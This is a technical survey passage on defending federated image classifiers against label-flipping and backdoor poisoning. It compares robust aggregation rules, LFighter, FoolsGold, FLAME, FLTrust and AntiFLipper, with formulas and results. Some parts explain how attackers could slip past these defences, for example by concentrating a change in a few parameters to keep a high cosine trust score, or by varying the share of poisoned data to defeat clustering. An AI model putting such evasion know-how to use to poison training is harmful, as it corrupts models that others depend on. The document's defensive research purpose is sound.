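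None of these theorems involves classes. A bound on distance limits the size of a change but not its direction, and a change of a given size may have no visible effect or may move the boundary between dogs and cats. A model could therefore satisfy all of the bounds and still recognise few dogs.

### What the rules should do to each attack

The size of the change is the first difference between the two attacks. Suppose that flipping any one of the ten classes changes a client's update by a vector of length $\delta$, and that the ten vectors point in unrelated directions. Flipping all ten classes then gives

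$$\|\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_{10}\|^2 = 10\,\delta^2.$$

Krum adds up squared distances, so an all-class flip stands out roughly ten times as much as a single-pair flip. The factor is approximate because the changes from different flips overlap in practice. Krum and Multi-Krum should still detect clients that flip all classes much more easily, and they completely discard the updates they detect. If they miss a client that flips a single pair, they accept its whole update, and Krum may even select it as the only update it uses.

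Rules that aggregate each parameter separately behave differently. The table shows how far each rule's result moves for one parameter when the attackers' average differs from the honest clients' average. It assumes many clients, 20% of them attackers, and normally distributed values with the same spread in both groups. All figures are in standard deviations of the honest clients' values, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest 20% of values.

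| Difference between attackers and honest clients | Shift of the mean | Shift of the trimmed mean | Shift of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The median removes two thirds of a large shift but almost none of a small one. When the attackers' values overlap heavily with those of honest clients, they fall on both sides of the median and move it about as much as they move the mean. The median and trimmed mean should therefore be little better than no defence if a single-pair label flip changes each parameter by less than the normal variation among honest clients.

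This suggests that Krum and Multi-Krum should stop all-class flips almost entirely but be unreliable against single-pair flips. The coordinate-wise rules should reduce all-class flips without eliminating them, and let through most of a small, consistent single-pair shift. RFA should resemble the coordinate-wise rules, since it reduces the weight of distant updates but excludes none.

The two-dimensional example exaggerates the role of chance. In a real network, each distance sums over many parameters, so random differences largely average out, and honest clients with the same class mix may have nearly equal scores. An attacker's neighbours are mostly honest clients (at least 29 of the 38 when there are 10 attackers among 50), so even a small consistent shift raises its score a little. Multi-Krum might detect that increase when clients have similar class mixes, but uneven mixes would hide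 it.

A single-pair flip may also be small overall but large in the few parameters that produce the two classes' scores. The median would limit such a change, while Krum could miss it. How much the flip stands out probably depends on the dataset. Late in training on MNIST, honest clients have little left to correct, so their updates should be small and similar, and a flipped pair should stand out. On CIFAR-10, honest clients still disagree about many dogs and cats, so a flip between those two classes may be harder to distinguish from honest updates.

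A small shift that gets past the aggregation rule doesn't necessarily accumulate, because honest clients correct the model more strongly as it gets worse at recognising dogs, although they correct a backdoor only indirectly.

### Early tests with flipped labels

Yin and colleagues tested their rules on MNIST in 2018, with the images split evenly and at random among the clients. In the first two experiments below, attackers flipped each label $y$ to $9-y$, and every client sent one gradient per round. In the last experiment, attackers chose their labels at random, and the clients trained to completion before the server combined their models once.

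| Model and attack | Attackers | Mean, no attack | Mean, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, inverse flip | 2 of 40 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| CNN, inverse flip | 1 of 10 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| Linear classifier, random labels | 1 of 10 | 91.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | not tested |

Both rules recovered most of the lost accuracy in the linear classifier. With the CNN, the median remained 7 points below the unattacked model. Yin and colleagues didn't run the median without attackers, so some of that gap may come from taking the median of ten noisy gradients rather than from the attack. The trimmed mean benefited from a trimming share set exactly to the attacker share, which a real server wouldn't know.

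Plain averaging lost 11 points of accuracy, which is surprising because one gradient per client per round is equivalent to pooled training, where 5% false labels should hardly matter. Long local training therefore can't be the only reason averaging does worse than a majority of correct labels would suggest. Yin and colleagues don't explain the drop, but their CNN reached only 94.3% even without an attack, when others reach 99%, which suggests that training was far from finished.

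These results fit the part of the hypothesis about all-class flips, but they don't test the rest, because Yin and colleagues didn't test flips between a single pair of classes and reported only overall accuracy. The experiments in the paper that introduced Bulyan used MNIST and CIFAR-10 but didn't include label flipping.

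## Can the server recognise poisoned clients from their updates?

Flipping labels between a single pair of classes may barely change a client's overall update, so some detectors use only the parameters that produce the class scores. Others compare the directions of clients' updates.

### What a false label does to the last layer

The earlier layers of a classifier turn an image into a list of features, $h$. The last layer then gives each class $k$ a score,

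$$o_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k.$$

The weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ make up that class's row of the layer. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{o_k} / \sum_j e^{o_j}$, so the loss for an image with label $y$ is

$$-\log p_y = -o_y + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}.$$

Write $y_k$ for a number that is 1 if $k$ is the label and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score $o_k$ is $p_k - y_k$, and the gradient for the weights in row $k$ is

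$$(p_k - y_k)\,h.$$

A training step moves each row in the opposite direction to its gradient. For example, a three-class model might be given a photograph of a dog and assign 20% to cat, 70% to dog and 10% to truck. The table shows how one step would change each row, leaving out the step size.

| Row | Honest label "dog" | False label "cat" | Effect of the false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | $-0.2h$ | $+0.8h$ | $+h$ |
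| Dog | $+0.3h$ | $-0.7h$ | $-h$ |
| Truck | $-0.1h$ | $-0.1h$ | $0$ |

Honest training raises the dog row along $h$ and lowers the cat row, while training on the false label does the reverse. The truck row moves the same way under both labels. The last column doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, but the size of the honest change does. If the model were 99% sure the image was a dog, an honest client would move the dog row by only $0.01h$ and an attacker would move it by $-0.99h$. Attackers should therefore stand out more as training goes on, provided honest clients keep the model accurate on dogs.

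Suppose the attacker has one image each of a cat, a dog and a truck, and relabels the cat as a dog, the dog as a truck and the truck as a cat. The false labels change the cat row by $h_{truck} - h_{cat}$, the dog row by $h_{cat} - h_{dog}$ and the truck row by $h_{dog} - h_{truck}$. All three rows change, but each gains one class's features and loses another's, so any features the two classes share cancel out. An all-class flip therefore changes more rows than a single-pair flip, but does not necessarily change each row more.

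These formulas hold exactly for the first local step, when honest clients and attackers still have the same model. The false label also affects earlier layers, but there its effect mixes with everything else the network is learning. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* measured this by training one client twice on CIFAR-10, first with correct labels and then with cats relabelled as dogs. The two whole updates differed in direction by only 0.41 degrees, while their last layers differed by 69 degrees and the cat and dog rows of that layer by 115 degrees.

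The figure for the whole update may exaggerate the contrast. Converted back to a change in the stored numbers, that update has a length of about 3,500, which is implausibly large for trained weights. Most of it probably comes from the running statistics that ResNet-18 stores about its inputs, which hardly depend on the labels. Even so, the cat and dog rows have only 1,026 of the network's 11.2 million parameters, so a detector that compares whole updates can easily miss a change there.

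### Plotting one class's row

Tolpegin and colleagues proposed an early detector of poisoned clients. The server subtracts the global model from each client's model and keeps only the differences in the parameters that feed the output for the suspected source class. It collects these differences over many rounds and rescales them so that every parameter has the same mean and variance. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and plots each update as a point in two dimensions.

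Tests of the detector used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with 50 clients that held similar class mixes. Each plot covered rounds 10 to 200, which at five clients per round gives about 950 points. The attackers' points formed a visibly separate group in every plot, with attacker shares from 2% to 20%, even though honest updates also change over such a long period. At a 2% share, the single attacker would have supplied only about 19 of the points.

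The method produces a plot, and someone must still decide which points belong to attackers. Tolpegin and colleagues didn't report detection recall or a false-positive rate. They suggest running the analysis before each aggregation, but one round would give only five points, and they tested it only on updates pooled across rounds. Waiting for more rounds gives the attackers time to act, though the delay may be tolerable because the model usually recovered in their experiments after the attackers stopped.

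The server must also know or guess the source class, or else repeat the analysis for all ten classes. A flip of dogs to cats should show up in the dog and cat plots. In the other eight, the attackers should look much like honest clients, but PCA will still spread the points along whatever direction varies most, so someone inspecting all ten plots could mistake ordinary variation for an attack. *Securing federated learning* (2025) still uses this approach, applying PCA to clients' parameter updates to find label flippers.

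### Finding the two classes automatically

Jebreel and colleagues designed LFighter in 2022 to remove the need for a known source class. When clients hold similar or moderately different class mixes, the server does the following in each round:

1. It measures how strongly each client changed each of the ten output rows, and adds up these lengths over all clients.
2. It takes the two rows with the largest totals as the suspected source and target classes.
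3. It divides the clients into two groups according to their changes to those two rows, using k-means, a method that puts each point in the group with the nearest centre.
4. It discards the group that is smaller or more tightly packed, and averages the remaining clients' models.

To compare the groups, the server finds each member's largest angle to any other member, averages these angles, and multiplies the average by the group's share of all clients to get a score. It discards the group with the lower score. Suppose 14 honest clients have an average largest angle of 80 degrees and 6 attackers have an average of 30 degrees. The scores are $0.7 \times 80 = 56$ and $0.3 \times 30 = 9$, so the server discards the attackers. If each group had ten members, the scores would be 40 and 15, and the server would still discard the attackers because of their smaller angles alone.

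LFighter is designed for label flips from one source class to one target class, and it assumes that attackers make up at most half of the clients holding the source class. Jebreel and colleagues tested it with attacker shares up to 50%. On MNIST, 100 clients trained a network with about 22,000 parameters for 200 rounds, and the attackers relabelled sevens as ones. On CIFAR-10, 20 clients trained ResNet-18 for 100 rounds, and the attackers relabelled dogs as cats. The table gives the coefficient of variation of source recall during training when clients had similar class mixes. Lower values mean steadier recall.

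| Attackers | MNIST, plain averaging | MNIST, LFighter | CIFAR-10, plain averaging | CIFAR-10, LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Recall was almost as steady with the LFighter defence at 40% attackers as it was without an attack. Jebreel and colleagues say that LFighter excluded every attacker on CIFAR-10 even at 50%, but recall was clearly less steady at that share. Losing half of the training data might explain this, or the server may have discarded the wrong group in some rounds.

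The MNIST attackers were also easy to find without looking at particular rows. Plots of the whole updates clearly separated honest from malicious clients on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. This fits the expectation that a single flipped pair stands out more on MNIST, but Jebreel and colleagues attribute the difference to network size. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations because the dataset and the network changed together.

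The CIFAR-10 experiment is also a weak test of how LFighter selects the rows. Dogs and cats are the classes that an unpoisoned model confuses most, so honest clients probably make large changes to those two rows anyway. If attackers relabelled automobiles as trucks instead, the dog and cat rows might still have the largest totals, and LFighter would then examine the wrong rows. Two groups of attackers flipping different pairs could cause a similar problem, because the server examines only one pair per round.

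Another weakness is that k-means always produces two groups, so even when every client is honest, the server discards some of them in every round. The top row of the table suggests that this did little harm when all clients held similar data, but it would do more harm if the discarded clients held most of the images of some class.

### Looking for clients that resemble each other

LFighter treats close resemblance between clients' updates as one sign of an attack, while FoolsGold relies on it entirely. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) designed FoolsGold in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* to stop an attacker who joins training under many false identities, called sybils. If all the sybils relabel ones as sevens, their updates keep pushing the model in the same direction. Updates from honest clients with different data should resemble each other less.

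The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and computes the cosine similarity of these sums for every pair of clients. The similarity is 1 if the two sums point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The server compares only the last layer, and can give more weight to the parameters that matter most for the predictions. Scaling up an update doesn't help an attacker avoid detection, because it doesn't change the update's direction.

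Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of clients $i$ and $j$, and $v_i$ the largest similarity that client $i$ has with anybody. An honest client may happen to resemble an attacker, so the server applies a correction called pardoning: if $v_j$ is larger than $v_i$, it multiplies $s_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. Each client then gets the weight

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j s_{ij}.$$

The server divides all the weights by the largest one, so that at least one client keeps its full influence. It then replaces each $\alpha_i$ with

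$$\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. This last step moves most weights to one of the two extremes. Without it, a thousand sybils with a weight of 0.05 each would still have the influence of 50 clients.

The invented example below has three honest clients and two attackers. Client C is honest but resembles the attackers.

| Client | Largest similarity | After pardoning | Rescaled weight | Final weight |
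|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A and B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Honest C | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Attackers D and E | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0 |

Without pardoning, C's final weight would also be 0.

Unlike most defences, FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority, but it does need at least one honest client with images of each class. Fung and colleagues tested it on MNIST with a linear classifier and ten honest clients, each of which held a single digit. Every client sent one gradient per round for 3,000 rounds. Without a defence, one attacker who relabelled ones as sevens reached an ASR of 35.9%, and two attackers reached 96.2%. These results fit the majority-label prediction, since only one honest client had any ones and the second attacker therefore gave the false labels a majority.

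With five attackers, FoolsGold kept the ASR to 2% or less for all 90 pairs of digits. It also stopped 990 attackers who were flipping ones to sevens against ten honest clients. In most of these tests the server compared only the current round's updates, because Fung and colleagues examined the use of past updates separately. They found that past updates mattered when attackers mixed correct images into their data and trained on one image at a time, which made each update noisier.

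FoolsGold assumes that attackers send similar updates, so a lone attacker keeps most or all of its weight, and the defence performed worst in this case. A lone attacker can also cause the server to penalise an honest client. When one client used a white pixel as a backdoor trigger for the label "7", the backdoor failed, but overall accuracy fell below 80% because the model no longer recognised many sevens. The attacker and the honest client that held the sevens were both raising the score for that digit, so they probably looked like accomplices. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum configured for one attacker. In their test, the combination stopped five sybils and a separate lone attacker at the same time, which neither defence could do alone.

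FoolsGold can also fail when honest clients are too similar, though the evidence conflicts. Fung and colleagues varied each client's data from a single digit to an even mix of digits, and the ASR on MNIST stayed below 1%. When Jebreel and colleagues split MNIST evenly among 100 clients, FoolsGold had an ASR close to 100% as soon as there were any attackers. They explain that the server penalised honest clients for resembling each other and kept some of the attackers.

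The difference in training could explain the conflict. Fung and colleagues' clients computed each update from only 50 images, so even honest clients with the same class mix sent rather different updates. Jebreel and colleagues' clients trained for three epochs on about 600 images, which averages out much of this variation. Adding up each client's past updates helps to expose sybils, but it would average out even more of the variation and so can also make honest clients look like sybils.

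On CIFAR-10 with an even split, Jebreel and colleagues describe FoolsGold as generally effective, since honest clients' updates vary more there. But with 40% attackers, the coefficient of variation of dog recall was 0.40 under FoolsGold, compared with 0.26 under plain averaging. The server also has to recognise returning clients to use their past updates. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, and that storing their models takes a lot of memory. The comparisons are fast for small groups. With 50 clients, they took Fung and colleagues' program less than 1.5 seconds.

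### Clustering, clipping and noise

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) defends against backdoors. It assumes that more than half of the clients are honest, but it doesn't assume that attackers resemble each other or that the server can tell which class is under attack. It is also designed to limit the harm from attackers it fails to detect.

The server first measures the angle between every pair of clients' models. A clustering method called HDBSCAN then looks for a dense group containing more than half of the clients, and the server discards everybody outside it. Attackers with several different backdoors therefore don't have to form a group of their own to be caught. Next, the server measures how far each client's model lies from the previous global model $G$, and takes the median of these distances, $S$. It shortens any accepted update that is longer than $S$:

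$$W_i' = G + (W_i - G)\min\left(1, \frac{S}{\|W_i - G\|}\right).$$

Finally, the server averages the shortened models with equal weights and adds random noise with standard deviation $\lambda S$ to every parameter. The median is calculated over all clients, including the discarded ones, so attackers can't raise the limit above the honest clients' range as long as they are a minority.

For images, $\lambda$ is 0.001. The CIFAR-10 network has about 2.7 million parameters, so the whole noise vector is still about 1.6 times as long as the median client's update. Because the noise points in a random direction, it disturbs the model much less than a deliberate change of the same length would.

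Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues justify the noise in FLAME with differential privacy, which limits how much a change in the data can alter the probability of any outcome. The limit is a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, and they set $\varepsilon$ to 3,705 for images. A factor of $e^{3705}$ rules out practically nothing, so the evidence for FLAME comes from its experiments.

In those experiments, 20 of the 100 clients training on CIFAR-10 were attackers. The main attack combined a backdoor with model poisoning. The attackers kept their models close to honest ones during training and then scaled up the updates. FLAME reduced the backdoor's ASR from 81.9% to 0% and kept accuracy at 91.9%, close to the 92.2% without an attack. With FLAME, three other backdoor attacks had ASRs between 0.5% and 4.0%. FLAME also raised accuracy from 46.7% to 91.3% under an untargeted attack that used crafted updates.

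FLAME achieved this without reliably recognising most attackers. In the main CIFAR-10 attack, 23.8% of the clients it rejected were attackers, and so were 13.8% of those it accepted. Rejecting clients at random would have given about 20% for both. (The paper calls the first figure a true positive rate, but its formula divides by all rejected clients, so the figure isn't recall.) Shortening the updates and adding noise must have provided much of the protection. Shortening counteracts an attacker who scales up an update, but it does much less against a label flipper, whose update is usually of ordinary length.

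A data poisoner can also make the clustering fail by varying the amount of false data. In a test on network traffic, 80 of 200 clients inserted a backdoor, each poisoning a random share (5% to 20%) of its data. Their models filled the gap between honest models and clearly poisoned ones. The clustering step rejected only honest clients, and the backdoor had an ASR of 100% when the server used that step alone. The complete defence reduced the ASR to 0%. However, if attackers outnumber honest clients in a round, they form the largest dense group, and FLAME discards the honest clients.

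### Flips of every class, and backdoors

An all-class flip can be easier to detect than the attack a detector was built for. LFighter examines only two rows, but when attackers flip every class, any two rows contain evidence. Rahman and colleagues tested this with 40% of clients swapping neighbouring labels. When clients had similar class mixes, LFighter found every attacker on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and excluded no honest clients. FLAME also found every attacker, but excluded 11% of honest clients on MNIST and 8% on CIFAR-10. Falsifying all the attackers' labels evidently made the angles between whole models large enough for FLAME to detect.

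This success depended on clients having similar data. When class mixes on CIFAR-10 were moderately uneven, LFighter found only 46% of the attackers and FLAME 42%. In the same setting, Rahman and colleagues found every attacker, without excluding an honest client, using a different check of the last layer. They compared the direction of each client's change to all ten rows with that of the median change, and gradually excluded clients that differed unusually strongly from it. Using all the rows makes sense when the attack flips every class, but if it flips only a single pair, eight of the rows would hold little evidence.

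Tolpegin and colleagues' plots should also reveal an all-class flip, whichever class the operator suspects, but the team tested only attacks that flip a single class to another. FoolsGold should detect attackers who all follow the same rule, such as adding one to every label, because their updates would still be similar. Fung and colleagues didn't test such an attack either.

Detectors that use the last layer are most likely to catch a backdoor while the global model is still learning it. At first, a triggered dog labelled "cat" changes the same two rows as an ordinary false label. But honest clients oppose the backdoor only indirectly, and once the model has learned it, the probability of "cat" on those images is close to 1, so $p_k - y_k$ is close to zero in every row. The attackers' updates may then look almost honest while the backdoor still works. By contrast, attackers who relabel ordinary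 dogs keep producing large errors, because honest clients keep correcting the model.

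## What do clean server data and client reports add?

Robust aggregation rules and most detectors only compare clients with one another, so they usually need most clients to be honest. A server can judge each client separately if it has other evidence about the task, such as a small set of correctly labelled images or the clients' own reports of how well the global model predicts their labels.

### Comparing each client with the server

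Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server about 100 clean images, which they call the root dataset. In each round the server does the following:

1. It trains its own copy of the global model on the root dataset, in the same way as the clients train theirs. This gives a server update, $\Delta_0$.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and $\Delta_0$, and sets negative values to zero. The result is the client's trust score:

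$$T_k = \max\left(0, \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right).$$

3. It stretches or shrinks every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust. With a server learning rate of 1, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{\sum_k T_k}\sum_k T_k\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k.$$

Suppose again that a model has one parameter that affects every class and one that mainly separates dogs from cats. The server's own update is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. One client is honest, one flips the labels of every class, and one relabels only dogs as cats.

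| Client | Update | Cosine with the server | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (0.60, 0.80) |
| All-class flip | (-0.6, -0.8) | -0.96 | 0 | not used |
| Dog-to-cat flip | (2.4, -0.7) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (0.96, -0.28) |

The trust scores add up to 1.56, so the honest client gets 62% of the weight and the dog-to-cat flipper gets 38%. The weighted average is (0.74, 0.38). Plain averaging would give (1.00, 0.03), which cancels almost everything the honest client learned about dogs and cats. FLTrust keeps about half of it, even though two of the three clients are attackers. If the dog-to-cat flipper multiplied its update by 100, FLTrust would give the same result.

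FLTrust uses the server's update only to set the trust scores and the length of the clients' updates, and leaves it out of the average. Cao and colleagues tested alternatives on MNIST, with class mixes that differed between clients. Without an attack, FLTrust had a test error of 5%, while training on the 100 root images alone gave 21%, so the clients' updates still helped. Adding the server's update to the average with a trust score of 1 raised the error to 7%, and keeping the negative scores raised it to 28%.

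### The original results

The main experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, and every client took one training step per round. For the untargeted attack, the attackers applied the inverse flip. For the targeted attack, they added images with a trigger and a false label to their data and multiplied their updates by 100. The table gives the results, in percent, for clients with different class mixes.

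| Dataset and measure | Plain averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST error, no attack | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| MNIST error, inverse flip | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| MNIST backdoor ASR | 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 error, no attack | 16 | 54 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 error, inverse flip | 21 | 56 | 27 | 45 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 backdoor ASR | 100 | 7 | 96 | 96 | 2 |

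FLTrust did best or equal best in every row with an attack. But the label flip was a weak test, because it raised the error of undefended averaging by only 2 points on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. The backdoor did much more harm, but it combined data poisoning with model poisoning. The attackers enlarged their updates, which FLTrust counters directly by rescaling them. Under undefended averaging on CIFAR-10, the backdoored model also had an error of 90%, so the attack may simply have made it label every image "bird", the attackers' target. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how FLTrust handles attackers who flip one class and send updates of ordinary length.

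FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority. When Cao and colleagues raised the share of attackers to 90% on MNIST, the error stayed close to that of undefended training without an attack. They also proved a bound on the final model's error for any number of attackers. The proof assumes a loss with a single minimum (strong convexity), which neural networks don't have, and a root dataset drawn from the same distribution as every client's data.

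A recent rerun of FLTrust confirmed its robustness but not its accuracy. In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) started from the official code and used the same attacks. On MNIST, FLTrust had 94.9% accuracy under the inverse flip, compared with 93.8% for plain averaging, and it reduced the backdoor's ASR from 100% to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's accuracy was 52.8% with the flip and 53.3% without an attack, well below the original 82% (an error of 18%). They suspect that the original experiment used a pretrained starting point or a preprocessing step that the paper doesn't mention. The flip did no damage in their test on Fashion-MNIST, where plain averaging reached 89.4% under attack and FLTrust 88.1%.

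### How a small targeted change keeps a good score

The cosine compares two whole updates and gives one number. Suppose an attacker's update is the server's update plus a change at right angles to it, with $\varepsilon$ times its length. The cosine is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},$$

which is 0.96 for $\varepsilon = 0.3$. In a network with a million parameters, the attacker could put that whole change into the thousand or so parameters that produce the scores for dogs and cats. Each of them would then move by about nine times as much as a typical parameter does in the server's update. If attackers held a fifth of the trust, the average would still contain nearly twice the typical movement in those parameters, all in the attackers' direction.

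Ordinary training gives a label flipper a similar update without deliberate design. When an attacker relabels one of the ten classes, training on the other nine still moves its update in the server's direction. An attacker that flips every class has no correct labels left, so its update is much more likely to get a low or negative score.

Perifanis and Pavlidis measured FLTrust's trust scores in their experiment with sketches. They gave the server 1,000 root images from the data on which it had first trained the model. Over 50 rounds, honest clients had average scores between 0.38 and 0.43, and malicious clients between 0.16 and 0.29. No client's score fell to zero, so FLTrust never excluded a client.

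| Attack | Malicious clients (of 10) | Their weight, plain averaging | Their weight, FLTrust | ASR, plain averaging | ASR, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles relabelled as donuts | 3 | 34% | 19% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Circles relabelled as donuts | 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Backdoor | 3 | 34% | 18% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| Backdoor | 5 | 50% | 27% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| Backdoor | 10 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

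FLTrust roughly halved the weight of the three malicious clients, but it cut the backdoor's ASR by a factor of twelve. Perifanis and Pavlidis infer that equalising the updates' lengths must also have helped, since plain averaging includes malicious updates at full length. With five malicious clients, the ASR was still rising at the end, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50, so FLTrust may only have slowed the backdoor. When all ten clients were malicious, FLTrust could only shift weight between poisoned updates.

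This experiment probably favoured the defence, because the clients trained only the last layer and the cosine didn't have to cover millions of other parameters.

### Testing each client's model class by class

The server can also use clean images to test each client's model. In *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the server a test set with equal numbers of images from every class. The server first measures the global model's accuracy on each class and assigns a higher risk to classes with lower accuracy. It then measures each client's model the same way, multiplies the model's accuracy on each class by that class's risk, and adds up the products. The server averages only the client models with the highest totals.

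For example, suppose the risk for each class is the global model's error rate on that class, 0.4 for dogs and 0.1 for cats. An honest client's model recognises 70% of dogs and 80% of cats, so its total is $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.36$. The model of a client that relabels dogs as cats might recognise 20% of dogs and 90% of cats, for a total of 0.17.

This works better against a flip of one class than comparing whole updates does, because the damage shows up directly in that class's accuracy. But a class can have a high risk simply because it is difficult, and the server always discards a fixed share of the clients, even if all of them are honest. Clean test images also can't reveal a backdoor, since none of them carries the trigger.

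### Asking clients how well the model fits their labels

AntiFLipper, which Rahman and colleagues designed against label flipping, needs no images on the server. Before training, each client runs the global model on its own data and reports how many images it has with each label and for how many of those the model predicted the same label. A client that has swapped its labels should report low accuracy, because a good global model still predicts the original labels.

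Low accuracy alone proves little, since an honest client may have many images of classes that the model finds hard. The server therefore works out what accuracy to expect from each client's class mix. Let $n_{ik}$ be the number of images with label $k$ at client $i$, $c_{ik}$ the number of those that the model got right, and $\tau_i$ the client's current trust. The pooled accuracy for class $k$ is

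$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{\sum_i \tau_i c_{ik}}{\sum_i \tau_i n_{ik}}.$$

If client $j$ reports an overall accuracy of $a_j$ and a share $\pi_{jk}$ of its images has label $k$, its residual is

$$r_j = a_j - \sum_k \pi_{jk}\hat{A}_k.$$

In a hypothetical example, a model with two classes recognises 60% of cats and 90% of trucks. Four clients have 100 images each and equal trust. The fourth client has 50 cats and 50 trucks, with all the labels swapped. The model classifies 20 of these cats as trucks and 5 of the trucks as cats, so only 25 of its 100 predictions match the false labels.

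| Client | Labelled cat / truck | Reported accuracy | Expected accuracy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, even mix | 50 / 50 | 75% | 62.5% | +12.5 points |
| Honest, mostly cats | 90 / 10 | 63% | 50.5% | +12.5 |
| Honest, mostly trucks | 10 / 90 | 87% | 74.5% | +12.5 |
| Flipper | 50 / 50 | 25% | 62.5% | -37.5 |

The pooled accuracies are 47.5% for cats and 77.5% for trucks, both too low because they include the flipper's report. The correction still works, since the client with mostly cats has the same residual as the client with mostly trucks, despite reporting an accuracy 24 points lower. Without the flipper, all three honest residuals would be zero.

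The server then adjusts each client's trust according to how far its residual lies from the average residual $\bar{r}$:

$$\tau_j \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \tau_j + \mathrm{sgn}(r_j - \bar{r})\,\eta\,(r_j-\bar{r})^2\right),$$

with $\eta = 0.1$, and rescales the trust of all remaining clients so that it adds up to one. In the example, the flipper's trust falls from 0.250 to 0.238 in one round, and each honest client's rises to 0.254. Trust carries over to the next round, so the evidence accumulates. It is also the client's weight in the average.

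Clients can lie in their reports. The flipper could evaluate the model on its original labels and report 75%, like the honest client with the same images. For that reason the server also checks the last layer of each client's update, which the client can't misreport without changing what it contributes to the model. The server takes the median of the clients' changes to each parameter in that layer, and computes the cosine similarity $s_j$ between client $j$'s change and this median change. A client fails the check if

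$$\frac{s_j - \mathrm{med}(s)}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}(s)} < -3,$$

where MAD is the median distance of the similarities from their own median. (The actual formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If the median similarity is 0.80 and the MAD is 0.05, every client below about 0.58 fails, and the server gives it the lowest residual of the round.

After two warm-up rounds, a client gets a flag whenever it fails this check or its trust drops below 5% of an equal share. The server excludes a client after six flags, but it never excludes more than 40% of all clients, so repeated mistakes can't remove every client.

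Rahman and colleagues tested AntiFLipper only against swaps of neighbouring labels, and the formula suggests that a flip of one class would be much harder to detect. Suppose an attacker has equal numbers of all ten classes and relabels its dogs as cats. If the pooled accuracies are right, its residual is

$$r = 0.1\,(C - A_{cat}),$$

where $C$ is the share of dogs that the model classifies as cats and $A_{cat}$ is its accuracy on cats. With $C = 0.2$ and $A_{cat} = 0.6$, the residual is only -4 points. A swap of every class might give about -70. Because the trust rule squares the difference, the attacker who flips one class would lose trust about 300 times more slowly. With 20 clients, it would need some 300 rounds to lose its initial trust of 0.05, and the CIFAR-10 experiments lasted 100.

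If the attack succeeds and the model classifies every dog as a cat, $C$ is 1 and the residual changes sign, to +4 points, so the attacker gains trust. The direction check would then have to detect the attacker by itself, even though most of the last layer would look normal.

### What the extra evidence costs

For many tasks, a hundred labelled images are cheap to collect. Cao and colleagues suggest paying people to label some digits, and note that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create clean text. A company that first trained its model centrally can keep some of its training data. But in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel and colleagues object that a server can't get realistic data without knowing what the clients hold, which federated learning is supposed to keep from it. Zhang and colleagues attribute FLTrust's good results in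 their benchmark to server data with the same distribution as the clients' data.

Cao and colleagues tested how much a mismatch matters by increasing the share of root images from a single class. The clients' MNIST images were evenly divided, and a fifth of the clients applied the inverse flip. The error was 5% when 60 of the 100 root images showed the same digit, but 78% when 80 did. On CIFAR-10, the error rose from 24% to 90% over the same range, and with 80 images from one class it was 90% even without an attack. A moderate imbalance is therefore harmless, but a server with a badly unrepresentative root dataset may be worse off than one with no defence.

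The number of root images also affects accuracy. Rassou and Gonzalez divided the MNIST clients into ten groups, each with its own root dataset. Without an attack, accuracy was 96.3% with 100 root images per group and 78.8% with 10. FLTrust also needs the root images to be clean, so an insider who can poison them can defeat it.

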